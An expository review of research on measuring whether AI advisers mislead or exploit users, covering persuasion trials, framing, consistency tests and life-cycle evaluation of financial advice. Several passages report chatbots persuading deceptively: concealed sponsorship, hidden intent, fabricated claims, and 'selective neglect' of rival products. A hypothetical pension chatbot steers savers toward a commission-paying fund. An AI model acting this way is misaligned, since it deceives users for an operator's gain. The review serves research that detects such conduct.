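None of these differences is statistically significant, but each group had only about 30 people. The interval for the dating task, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from roughly 6 points fewer switches to 20 points more. Tsuchiya and Baba also recruited 88 new people for the human-like panels and compared them with people from an earlier part of the study, so participants were not randomly assigned to a version. GPT-4o also wrote new explanations in character, which may have added or dropped details. The results suggest that faces and names do not have a very large effect, but a moderate effect remains possible.

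An older experiment varied the form of the advice. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each described a man in a mental health emergency, with his race and religion assigned at random. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. Some worked without AI. Others got advice from a version of GPT-2, an early language model. For some of them, the researchers had trained the model to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag for risk of violence.

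The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means race or religion made no difference to the odds of calling the police. A ratio of 1.54 would raise a 30% chance of a police call to about 40%.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black or white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
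| Non-experts, Black or white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

All four ratios for the biased instruction differ significantly from 1, and none of those for the flag do. That alone doesn't prove that the two forms have different effects. For clinicians and race, the confidence intervals overlap so much that the gap between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be chance. How far people followed the biased model is better evidence. An instruction to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82, while a flag multiplied them by 0.87, a gap too large to plausibly be chance.

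The two forms are not quite equivalent. Given the participants' instructions, a flag for violence points towards the police, but "you should call" also implies that the recommendation is based on an assessment of what to do. When the model favoured medical help, the instruction arm read a recommendation while the flag arm saw nothing. A flag is also not a neutral baseline. *Owning Decisions*, an article on AI decision support, argues that descriptive systems don't provide value-free information either, and a designer who flags violence has already decided which risk deserves attention. Non-experts largely ignored flags even when the model was unbiased, so although flags protected people from bad advice, they may also have deprived them of good advice.

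### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) came closer to the pension adviser's situation in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. In every session, the software randomly picked a fifth of the displayed books and treated them as sponsored.

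| Arm | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chat, with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat, with a model instructed to persuade | 61.2% |
| Persuasive chat with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Persuasive chat with a model instructed to hide its intent | 40.7% |

Readers choosing at random among the displayed books would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they suited readers no better on average than the others, and better books can't explain the 34-point gap between neutral and persuasive chat. The coin flip in the trial with expert analysts serves the same purpose.

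Those 34 points may reflect differences in content as well as presentation. The two chat arms shared a catalogue and an interface, but the persuasive model wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each rival. It more often linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes and made claims that nobody could check against the catalogue. It occasionally made things up. It also gave rival books flat descriptions and added warnings about them, which Salvi and colleagues call "selective neglect". These two tactics best predicted that a reader would choose a sponsored book, ahead of any praise. The experiment left the choice of tactics to the models in each conversation, so these are only associations. A fully matched version would give every reader the same claims about every book, at the same length, and vary only the style.

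It is unclear whether the readers were worse off. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those in the persuasive arms kept it about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasive arms and by 1 percentage point in the search arm.

### Labels that add one fact

In the labelled arm of the book experiment, the model's wording barely changed, but readers learned one more fact, that someone was paying for the promotion. This is nearly the reverse of the matched design. The label lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, with an interval from about 12 points lower to 1 point higher. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the labelled arm two weeks after the unlabelled one, and the model sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. It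 still suggests that disclosing a commission would undo only a small part of the effect of the pension adviser's wording.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested labels on a chatbot that worked product advertisements into its answers. They randomly assigned 179 people to a chatbot without ads, with hidden ads or with ads under a small "Sponsored" link. Each version ran on two models, making six groups of about 30 people. In an article for Inside Retail, two of the researchers give the example of someone who asks for a diet and exercise plan and gets a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app.

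With the stronger model, people rated the chatbot with hidden ads as more credible and helpful than the one without ads. Ratings were lower when the ads were labelled. About half of the people in the labelled groups did not notice the label, and only four clicked on it. The chatbots with hidden and labelled ads used the same advertising instructions, so they differed little apart from the label. The chatbot without ads is a less close comparison, because the ads added products and links, which some people mistook for references. Tang and colleagues also relied mainly on ratings and people's own accounts of being influenced, so the study is better evidence that people overlook advertising in a chat than of how much it changes what they buy.

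### Persuasion through sheer numbers of claims

If AI systems persuade mainly by supplying facts, holding the facts constant will remove most of their influence. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this may often happen. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies and counted the checkable claims it made. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction.

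Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among models with their developers' own training. When the eight strategies were compared, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so other differences may explain some of the association. For example, a model that cites more evidence may also sound more authoritative. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a later, more direct test, in which limiting the AI's output reduced its persuasiveness to human levels.

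These results complicate the split between six points and twelve. If the adviser makes 25 claims for Fund B, a faithful neutral statement must contain all 25. Some savers may be impressed by the length of the list without weighing what is on it. That looks like a weakness in reasoning, but in this experiment its effect would count as information. So would the effect of any false claims, because the neutral statement would repeat them. One version of GPT-4o became more persuasive when told to rely on information, but the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A fact-checker therefore has to go through the list before anyone treats the six points as legitimate influence.

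### When the wording is itself a clue

Psychologists have traditionally regarded framing effects as irrational because the descriptions being compared are logically equivalent. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that this conclusion also requires that listeners can infer nothing relevant to their decision from the speaker's choice of description. If they can, someone who responds to the wording may be reasoning well.

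Speakers seem to choose their words in informative ways. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, describe a 500 ml glass that contains 250 ml of water. People tend to call it half full if it started empty and half empty if it started full, so a listener who hears "half full" can guess that water was poured in. In another example, shoppers prefer minced beef described as 75% lean to the same beef described as 25% fat. One explanation, described by Leong (2017), is that "lean" makes people think of the beef's good points first, which has nothing to do with its value. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out the alternative, that "75% lean" implies that beef is usually less lean than this, which is useful information for a shopper who knows little about beef.

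*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* goes further and denies that rational people must, as a general rule, ignore differences in presentation. If that is right, the pension adviser's twelve points may not be evidence of exploitation. Savers who read that Fund B "beat the market in eight of the last ten years" may conclude that the adviser thinks well of the fund, or that most funds do worse. Both are sensible guesses if the adviser is knowledgeable and honest.

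The best reply is to measure what people infer. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes the same problem in surveys about imaginary situations. For example, when researchers call a country a democracy, respondents also change their beliefs about where it is. In the pension experiment, researchers can ask every saver how Fund B compares with a typical fund and which fund the adviser thinks is better for them. If the answers match across arms, leaked information probably doesn't explain the twelve points.

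If the answers differ, researchers can add an arm in which savers read the neutral statement plus one sentence that makes the inference explicit, such as "The adviser thinks Fund B is the better choice for you." Suppose 52% of them choose Fund B. Then the implied recommendation could account for six of the twelve points, leaving six for tone, order and other factors. Researchers could also tell savers that a coin flip chose between two wordings. If savers believe this, the wording reveals nothing to them about the adviser's opinion, and any remaining difference must have another cause.

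People can make a reasonable inference and still be wrong. If the operator designed the chatbot to sell Fund B, its enthusiasm isn't evidence of the fund's quality, and savers who trust the wording draw a false conclusion even though the sentence is true. This is closer to deception than to exploitation of judgment if they had no reason to suspect a commission, but exploitation is the better description if they knew about the commission and still took the enthusiasm as evidence. So researchers should also record what savers believe about who pays the adviser.

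### Why selective facts escape

Researchers who study news distinguish two kinds of framing. Equivalence framing presents identical facts from different angles. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* explains that emphasis framing selects different facts that are equally true. Information-matched variants can detect only equivalence framing, because the researchers take their list of facts from the adviser. Suppose the chatbot never mentions that Fund A holds nearly the same shares as Fund B. The neutral statement won't mention it either, so both groups of savers will be missing the same fact. Researchers would then count the effect of the omission in the six points attributed to information.

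To find it, researchers need an arm that receives a fuller list of facts. Suppose only 36% of savers choose Fund B after reading this list. The adviser's 18 points now divide differently:

| Step | Share choosing Fund B | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No advice to full facts | 40% to 36% | −4 points |
| Full facts to the adviser's selection | 36% to 46% | +10 points |
| Adviser's selection to the adviser's own wording | 46% to 58% | +12 points |

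Full information would have lowered Fund B's share by four points. The six-point rise that looked like the effect of harmless information is therefore a ten-point rise from leaving facts out, minus those four points. Compared with savers who know the relevant facts, the adviser has raised Fund B's share by 22 points.

It is hard to decide what belongs on the fuller list. There is always another true fact about a pension fund, and a list that is too long may impress or exhaust savers by its length alone. An operator could fairly complain if its critics wrote the list after seeing the results. Researchers can ask independent pension specialists to write it before the trial, or ask savers what they would want to know, but either way they have to judge which facts are relevant, which they didn't have to do in the simpler comparison.

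## Testing whether decisions contradict one another

Specialists may never agree on which facts a saver needs, but they can still catch some mistakes by asking her the same question in two ways. Suppose she picks Fund B over Fund A when the chatbot gives Fund B's fee as 1.5% a year, but picks Fund A when it gives the same fee as £1,500 a year on her £100,000. If nothing else has changed, one of her choices must be wrong, even if specialists can't tell which, unless the two funds are equally good for her. In that case the contradiction does her no harm.

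The number of contradictions gives a minimum for the number of mistakes but not a maximum, because a saver who gives the same answer twice may be wrong both times. If 22 of 100 savers contradict themselves across two questions, and none of those 22 is indifferent between the funds, at least 22 of the 200 decisions are wrong.

These tests rely on two requirements. Invariance means that a decision should stay the same when only an irrelevant feature of the question changes, such as the units of a fee. Coherence means that a person's decisions should not contradict one another. People can violate them in several ways:

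| Violation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing reversal | The choice changes when only the description changes | Choosing Fund B at "1.5%" and Fund A at "£1,500" |
| Dominated choice | Another option is better in some respect and worse in none | Paying 0.8% for a fund when an identical one costs 0.1% |
| Intransitivity | Preferences run in a circle | Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A |
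| Incoherent probabilities | Stated chances cannot all be true together | Giving a 60% chance that interest rates will rise and 60% that they won't |

A dominated choice involves only one decision, which conflicts with the person's wish to have more money. The other three can also cost money. Someone who believes there is a 60% chance that rates will rise and a 60% chance that they won't should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if they rise and 60p for one worth £1 if they don't. Buying both costs her £1.20, and she gets back £1 whatever happens.

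### Purchases that conflict

Economists can look for contradictions in what people buy without asking about their goals. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, she must like the first more, since she could have bought the other and had money left over.

Take a person who buys two goods on two occasions. The pairs in brackets give the price, or the quantity, of each good:

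| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 + 8 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | (2, 4) |
| (2, 1) | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 | (4, 2) |

Each time, she paid 10 for one bundle when the other cost 8. The first purchase implies that she prefers (2, 4), and the second that she prefers (4, 2). No fixed ranking of the bundles can explain both purchases.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this test to longer chains. If someone's purchases show that she likes bundle 1 at least as much as bundle 2, and bundle 2 at least as much as bundle 3, no purchase may show that she strictly prefers bundle 3 to bundle 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea from Paul Samuelson's work in 1938 to S. N. Afriat's 1967 proof that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some stable, well-behaved scale of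 satisfaction could account for all of them.

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so Afriat also proposed an index of how bad a failure is. The researcher picks a number e between 0 and 1 and counts a purchase as evidence of preference only if the alternative cost no more than e times what the person spent. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the person spent 10 and the alternative cost 8, so the conflict persists while 10e is greater than 8 and disappears at e = 0.8, which is the index. On one interpretation, her choices make sense if we allow her to waste up to 20% of each budget.

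Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure the same failure by how much money a trader could extract from it. An imaginary trader buys (2, 4) when it costs 8 and sells it to this person when she will pay 10, then does the same with (4, 2). The trader makes 4 in total and she spends 20, so the money pump index is 4/20, or 0.2. For purchases x at prices p and x′ at prices p′, the formula is

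[p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′)

where p·x is the cost of bundle x at prices p.

Here the two indices match, since 0.2 is 1 − 0.8, but they can differ widely. Suppose the alternative had cost 8 on the first occasion and 9.90 on the second. Afriat's index would be 0.99, because a 1% allowance removes the second half of the contradiction, so the lapse looks trivial. The money pump index would be 2.10/20, or 10.5%, because it adds both gaps.

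Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of food purchases by 494 American households. They found that 396 households violated GARP at some point, but the typical violation was worth only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. The researchers knew the shelf prices but not every coupon, so they tested whether errors in the prices could explain the violations. They could not reject that explanation for any household. The index is also hard to compute. With 26 four-week periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles of purchases, so they checked only cycles of up to four purchases. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that the average and median versions of the index are impractical for large datasets.

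Most choices about pensions or treatment don't involve a series of budgets. For these, researchers can use Houtman and Maks's 1985 approach, which *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* describes as finding the largest set of a person's decisions that don't contradict one another. If a saver makes ten choices and researchers have to discard two to remove the contradictions, her score is 8 out of 10.

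### Contradictions that the advice caused

People contradict themselves even without advice. If a researcher found that 22% of the pension adviser's savers switched funds when the fee was restated, the researcher would not yet know whether the adviser had contributed to the switching. Some savers would have switched even if the question had been repeated in the same words, because they were distracted, undecided or clicked the wrong button.

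To allow for both problems, researchers randomly assign savers to receive advice or not. Within each arm, they ask a random half about the funds again with the fee restated, and ask the other half the identical question again. Suppose these are the results:

| Savers | Switch when the fee is restated | Switch when the question is repeated | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised | 22% | 10% | 12 points |
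| Not advised | 12% | 10% | 2 points |

The advice added (22 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 10 points of contradiction. Subtracting the switching rate on the repeated question doesn't change this result, because both groups switched equally often on it, but researchers can't know that in advance. If 17% of advised savers had switched on the repeated question, the advice would have added only 3 points, and most of the adviser's apparent effect on framing would have been general indecision.

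This estimate combines four percentages, each with its own error, so it needs a large sample. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point estimate runs from about 1 to 19 points with 200 savers in each of the four groups, and from about 6 to 14 with 1,000 in each. Researchers should also separate the two decisions with time or unrelated questions, because savers who remember their first answer may repeat it to look consistent. The new wording must not give savers new information about the funds or the adviser's opinion, because that may make switching sensible.

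The ten extra percentage points of contradiction show that advised savers make more mistakes of this kind. To count as exploitation, the mistakes must also run against the savers' interests, and the operator's commission suggests which direction to check. Of 1,000 advised savers who see both versions of the fee, 220 switch funds. Suppose 170 choose Fund B when the fee is a percentage, which is how the chatbot always states it, and Fund A when it is in pounds, while the other 50 do the opposite. If the direction were random, each group would contain about 110 people, and the larger would rarely exceed 125.

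Percentages might make Fund B look cheap to anyone, so unadvised savers serve as a comparison group. If the 120 of them who switch split evenly between the two directions, the advice is the likelier cause of the uneven split among advised savers. The chatbot may, for example, keep calling any fee under 2% low, which gives savers an anchor that works only in percentages. If the 220 advised switchers had split evenly, the adviser would have confused people without earning the operator anything. Researchers need to randomise which version comes first, because otherwise a general drift towards one fund between the first question and the second would look like an effect of the wording.

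### Dominated choices in real markets

Many people make costly mistakes with no adviser involved. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010), in *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, asked people to divide $10,000 among four funds that all tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The researchers paid participants according to how their portfolios later performed. Since the funds held essentially the same shares and provided participants with no other services, the best portfolio put everything in the cheapest fund.

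Choi and colleagues found that few people chose the index fund with the lowest fees. Even when the researchers set out the fees clearly, over 80% of participants failed to minimise them. Participants relied heavily on each fund's annual return since it began, although this measure can differ between two funds that track the same index because they began in different years. Financially literate people paid lower fees. Those who chose expensive funds were less confident in their choices, which suggests that some of them sensed a mistake they couldn't identify.

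Real insurance choices show a similar pattern. *Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) studied 23,894 employees of an American firm who chose from health plans that differed only in their premiums and in how they shared costs. One difference was the deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts to contribute. If, for example, lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $500 adds $600 a year to the premium, an employee who chooses the lower deductible saves at most $500 and ends the year at least $100 worse off, however ill she becomes.

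Most of the employees chose dominated plans. Herman, Leung and Yearick (2016), in *Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?*, a review of the research for actuaries, note that 35 of the 36 low-deductible plans were worse than the matching $1,000-deductible plan before tax, and 30 of them were worse after tax. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, in an earlier version of the study, call the menu a "litmus test" because the usual reasons for buying an expensive policy, caution and expected illness, cannot justify a plan that costs more in every state of health. Some employees may still have had no savings and preferred a steady premium to a sudden bill, even at a higher total cost.

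Many other firms also offer dominated plans. *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans* (Liu and Sydnor, 2022) estimates that at roughly half of the firms offering both high- and low-deductible plans, the high-deductible plan dominates, and that choosing it typically saves over $500 a year.

Mistakes like these are so common that an AI adviser could prevent many of them and still exploit people. If 60% of unadvised savers choose a dominated fund and 45% of advised savers do, the advice has helped on average. But if everyone in that 45% chose the one dominated fund that pays a commission, that would be a reason to examine the adviser more closely. For each dominated option, researchers should record how much it costs the saver and who receives the money.

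### Advisers that contradict themselves

Researchers can put the same paired questions to the adviser, which is cheaper than recruiting savers. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this with moral dilemmas. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 and compared them with people who answered the same dilemmas (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). They varied whether a given outcome required acting or doing nothing, and whether choosing it meant answering "yes" or "no".

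In one dilemma, a person hates their job, but the job helps many others. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in questions like this, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, which is an extreme omission bias. The models were also biased towards answering "no". In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, reversing the question shifted people's judgments by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

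The bias towards "no" is the clearer error. A model that answers "no" to both "Should I leave the meeting?" and "Should I stay in it?" has ruled out every option. Omission bias is less clearly an error, because some philosophers hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a model could apply that view consistently. Even so, a pension chatbot that discourages people from acting will tend to keep them in their current fund, which is profitable for the operator if employers enrol new staff in Fund B.

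Chatbot tuning may be the source of both biases. Llama 3.1 showed them after its developer tuned it as a chatbot, but the untuned version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Developers often tune chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and an inconsistent chatbot can earn good ratings if each answer sounds reasonable on its own. Cheung and colleagues did not test whether users follow such advice. All three researchers also worked on the later donation experiment, in which Maier and colleagues detected no effect of AI advice on how much people gave.

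Models' answers need the same correction for noise as savers' decisions. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The model answered "yes" 14% of the time to "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time to "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" This gap is weaker evidence of a reversal than it looks, because the model refused or gave no clear verdict in 69% of its answers to the first question. The two questions also differ slightly in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being what you should do. A better comparison kept "Should I" but described the scenario in full instead of only naming it, and the share of "yes" answers rose to 100%.

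Himmelreich also found that the answers changed over time. On 5 March the model answered "yes" to the original question 30% of the time. Nine days later, with identical wording and the same version of the model, the figure was 14%. He suspects a change to OpenAI's safety filters. Anyone who tested one wording on the first date and another on the second could have mistaken this drift for a framing effect, so researchers should mix the wordings and repeat each one many times on the same day. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were also highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

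### An early test of whether people follow inconsistent advice

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied the first public version of ChatGPT two weeks after its release. They asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers on each side.

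The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers, chosen at random, and one of two trolley dilemmas. In one dilemma the participant could pull a switch, and in the other they could push a stranger off a bridge. The advice changed people's judgments in both, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority view. The advice had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

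These results come from only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited. Krügel and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude anyone who could not correctly identify both the adviser and its advice, and 59% failed. The rest had presumably read the advice more carefully than most people would, so the effect on a typical user may be smaller. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two further studies with a total of 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice also affected some decisions outside morality, but it had no effect when it recommended taking a smaller reward immediately.

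An inconsistent adviser of this kind makes people's decisions depend on how they phrase a question. That is a serious fault, but if the inconsistency is random, it benefits no one in particular. Researchers would check whether the pension adviser's contradictions tend to favour Fund B, as they would with savers' contradictions.

### Forecasts that cannot all be true

Advice about the future raises the problem of late answers directly. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models by asking them for the probabilities of logically related events. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the two should add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model:

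V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

When q = 1 − p, the terms in the outer brackets add up to 1 and V is zero. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, V is about 0.01, and the researchers counted any V at least this large as a failure. A small tolerance is sensible because a model's answer to the same question varies a little between runs.

The table gives four of the ten checks, with the failure rate of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The last column shows how closely inconsistency tracked inaccuracy across the forecasters tested, where 1 would be a perfect match. The first figure in each cell is for questions from forecasting websites, and the second is for questions based on news articles.

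| Check | What coherence requires | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

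The conditional check is the most promising, since researchers can run it today and its results seem to give some indication of accuracy years from now. But the sample of forecasters was small, and stronger models may be better at both passing the check and forecasting accurately. Results on the negation check correlated with accuracy on one set of questions but not on the other. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will show whether the link holds over longer periods.

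Making a model consistent does not make it accurate. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. When researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions on one check, the model did better on that check but not reliably on others, and its accuracy did not reliably improve.

More recent results are mixed. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) put 14 related questions about share prices to GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, for each of 100 combinations of stock and day. In 48 of the 100, a trader could have guaranteed a profit of at least 0.1% of the amount staked, which is more than rounding could produce. A guaranteed profit of 1% was possible in only six. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two simple consistency checks. How researchers ask the questions may account for some of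 the difference. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) attributes incoherence to asking about each event separately, which gives the model no chance to reconcile its answers. People often ask chatbots about related events separately too, in conversations weeks apart.

### Consistent mistakes and sensible contradictions

An adviser can pass all of these tests by misleading people in the same direction every time. If the pension chatbot convinces savers that fees don't matter, they will choose Fund B whether the fee is shown as 1.5% or £1,500, and they may contradict themselves less often than unadvised savers do. A low rate of contradiction therefore doesn't show that an adviser isn't misleading people. An operator could even meet a consistency target by making the sales pitch more forceful. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a related point about models in the title of their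 article, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

Some contradictions are also reasonable. Between two decisions, a saver may learn something, lose her job, or change her mind about when to retire. Two adults who take turns doing the shopping can produce conflicting purchases even if each is consistent. Echenique and colleagues tested for one such cause by checking whether households contradicted themselves more when the comparison included the summer peak in ice-cream sales, and found no sign that they did. Asking both questions within an hour rules out most changes of circumstance, though not learning.

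Short tests can miss many contradictions. A saver who contradicts herself on one pair of questions in eight has about a 67% chance of answering three pairs without a contradiction, and a 26% chance of answering ten. Purchases are often even less informative. If someone has much more money to spend on one occasion than on another, and prices barely change, everything she could afford on the poorer occasion costs less than her budget on the richer one. Two choices that each use up her money then cannot conflict, even if both are foolish.

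To see how much a test can detect, researchers often simulate people who choose at random and count how many fail. When Echenique and colleagues did this with their grocery data, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real ones, so the random shoppers looked far more rational than the real families. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random choice is a poor model of irrationality and that a better one is hard to find, because there are many more ways to be irrational than to be rational. Researchers testing an adviser can at least simulate the specific fault they suspect, such as savers choosing Fund B whenever the fee is a percentage, and add questions until the test would usually catch it.

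## Comparing advised decisions with a model of good decisions

To detect an adviser that misleads people in the same direction every time, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from people's own decisions. One candidate is a normative model, which formally describes what a well-reasoned decision would be, given stated goals and beliefs. For a saver, for example, researchers write down what she wants and what she can reasonably expect, work out which decision follows, and compare it with the one she made after taking advice. They then express the difference in money, because a decision can be far from the model's and still cost her almost nothing.

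### The cost of the wrong stock share

Suppose the pension adviser tells everyone to hold 75% of their savings in stocks and the rest in a safe asset. The standard rule for this decision goes back to a 1969 paper by the economist Robert Merton. It gives each possible stock share w a score:

wμ − ½γσ²w²

Here μ is the expected excess return, or how much more stocks are expected to earn each year than the safe asset. Volatility, σ, measures how widely yearly returns vary, and γ is the saver's risk aversion. A saver with a risk aversion of 4 would give up about 2% of her wealth to avoid a coin flip that could add or remove 10% of it, while a saver with a risk aversion of 2 would give up about 1%.

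The score is highest when the stock share is

w* = μ / (γσ²)

and a saver who holds w instead loses ½γσ²(w − w*)² of her wealth each year. With an excess return of 5% and volatility of 18%, the adviser's 75% has very different costs for different people:

| Risk aversion | Best stock share | Yearly loss from holding 75% | Loss on £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 0.0015% | £1.50 |
| 4 | 39% | 0.86% | £860 |
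| 6 | 26% | 2.36% | £2,360 |

A saver with a risk aversion of 4 can expect to earn about £1,820 more each year with 75% in stocks than with 39%, but the extra risk is as bad for her as losing £2,680. The £860 difference would not appear as a loss in her account, so a run of good returns would not show that the advice suited her.

Researchers can measure the effect of the advice by calculating this loss for every saver in a randomised trial and comparing the advised and unadvised groups. If unadvised savers lose an average of £500 a year and advised savers lose £650, the advice costs savers about £150 a year on average. This comparison doesn't show whether the advice does so by exploiting a weakness in their reasoning, which the experiments with matched facts test.

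### A simulated lifetime of following GPT-5.2

Merton's basic rule assumes that savers have no income from work. Life-cycle models add wages, unemployment, taxes and retirement, and economists use them to study how people should save and invest over a lifetime. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a life-cycle model to evaluate advice from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model.

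The researchers first asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend, and one asking how to invest. They removed answers that seemed AI-generated or too vague, which left 952 respondents. The requests for spending and investment advice were short, averaging 27 words each, and only about a third of people gave a dollar amount when describing their finances.

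Choukhmane and colleagues then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death, at 90 at the latest. Each year, every simulated person sent GPT-5.2 messages written by a randomly chosen respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with any figures in them replaced by the simulated person's own. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the written advice into dollar amounts. In one example, a 26-year-old with an income of $68,810 and savings of $24,380 received advice that translated into spending $44,378 that year, adding $5,400 to bonds and putting $12,445 into diversified stock funds. The simulation then drew that year's market returns and any change in pay or employment before moving to the next year. GPT-5.2 had no memory of its earlier advice.

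The advice did well on the broad principles. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. But almost all simulated people who followed the advice every year owned stocks and had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. The recommended stock share averaged about 65% and declined after about age 45, in line with most life-cycle models. Nearly all of the stock was in diversified funds. The advice also responded sensibly to what people wrote. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of their income when they mentioned inflation or a possible recession.

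The details fitted the theory less well:

| | GPT-5.2's advice | Life-cycle model |
|---|---|---|
| Spending after job loss | Falls by about half, like income | Barely falls, because people use their savings |
| Yearly withdrawals in retirement | Over 98% are at or below 4% of savings | Almost none are below 4% |
| Saving rates | 31% are multiples of 10% | Vary smoothly with circumstances |
| Stock share after markets move | Drifts with the market | Returns to its target |

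Choukhmane and colleagues also looked for the preferences that would make the advice right. The best fit was a risk aversion of 5.3, which is unremarkable, and a discount factor of 1.034. The discount factor is the weight a person gives to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's, and economists usually expect it to be below 1. The advice would therefore suit someone who cares more about next year than this one. By the model's standard, people who follow the advice save too much. Anyone who judged it by wealth alone would think it excellent, because it leaves people with over $1 million at retirement.

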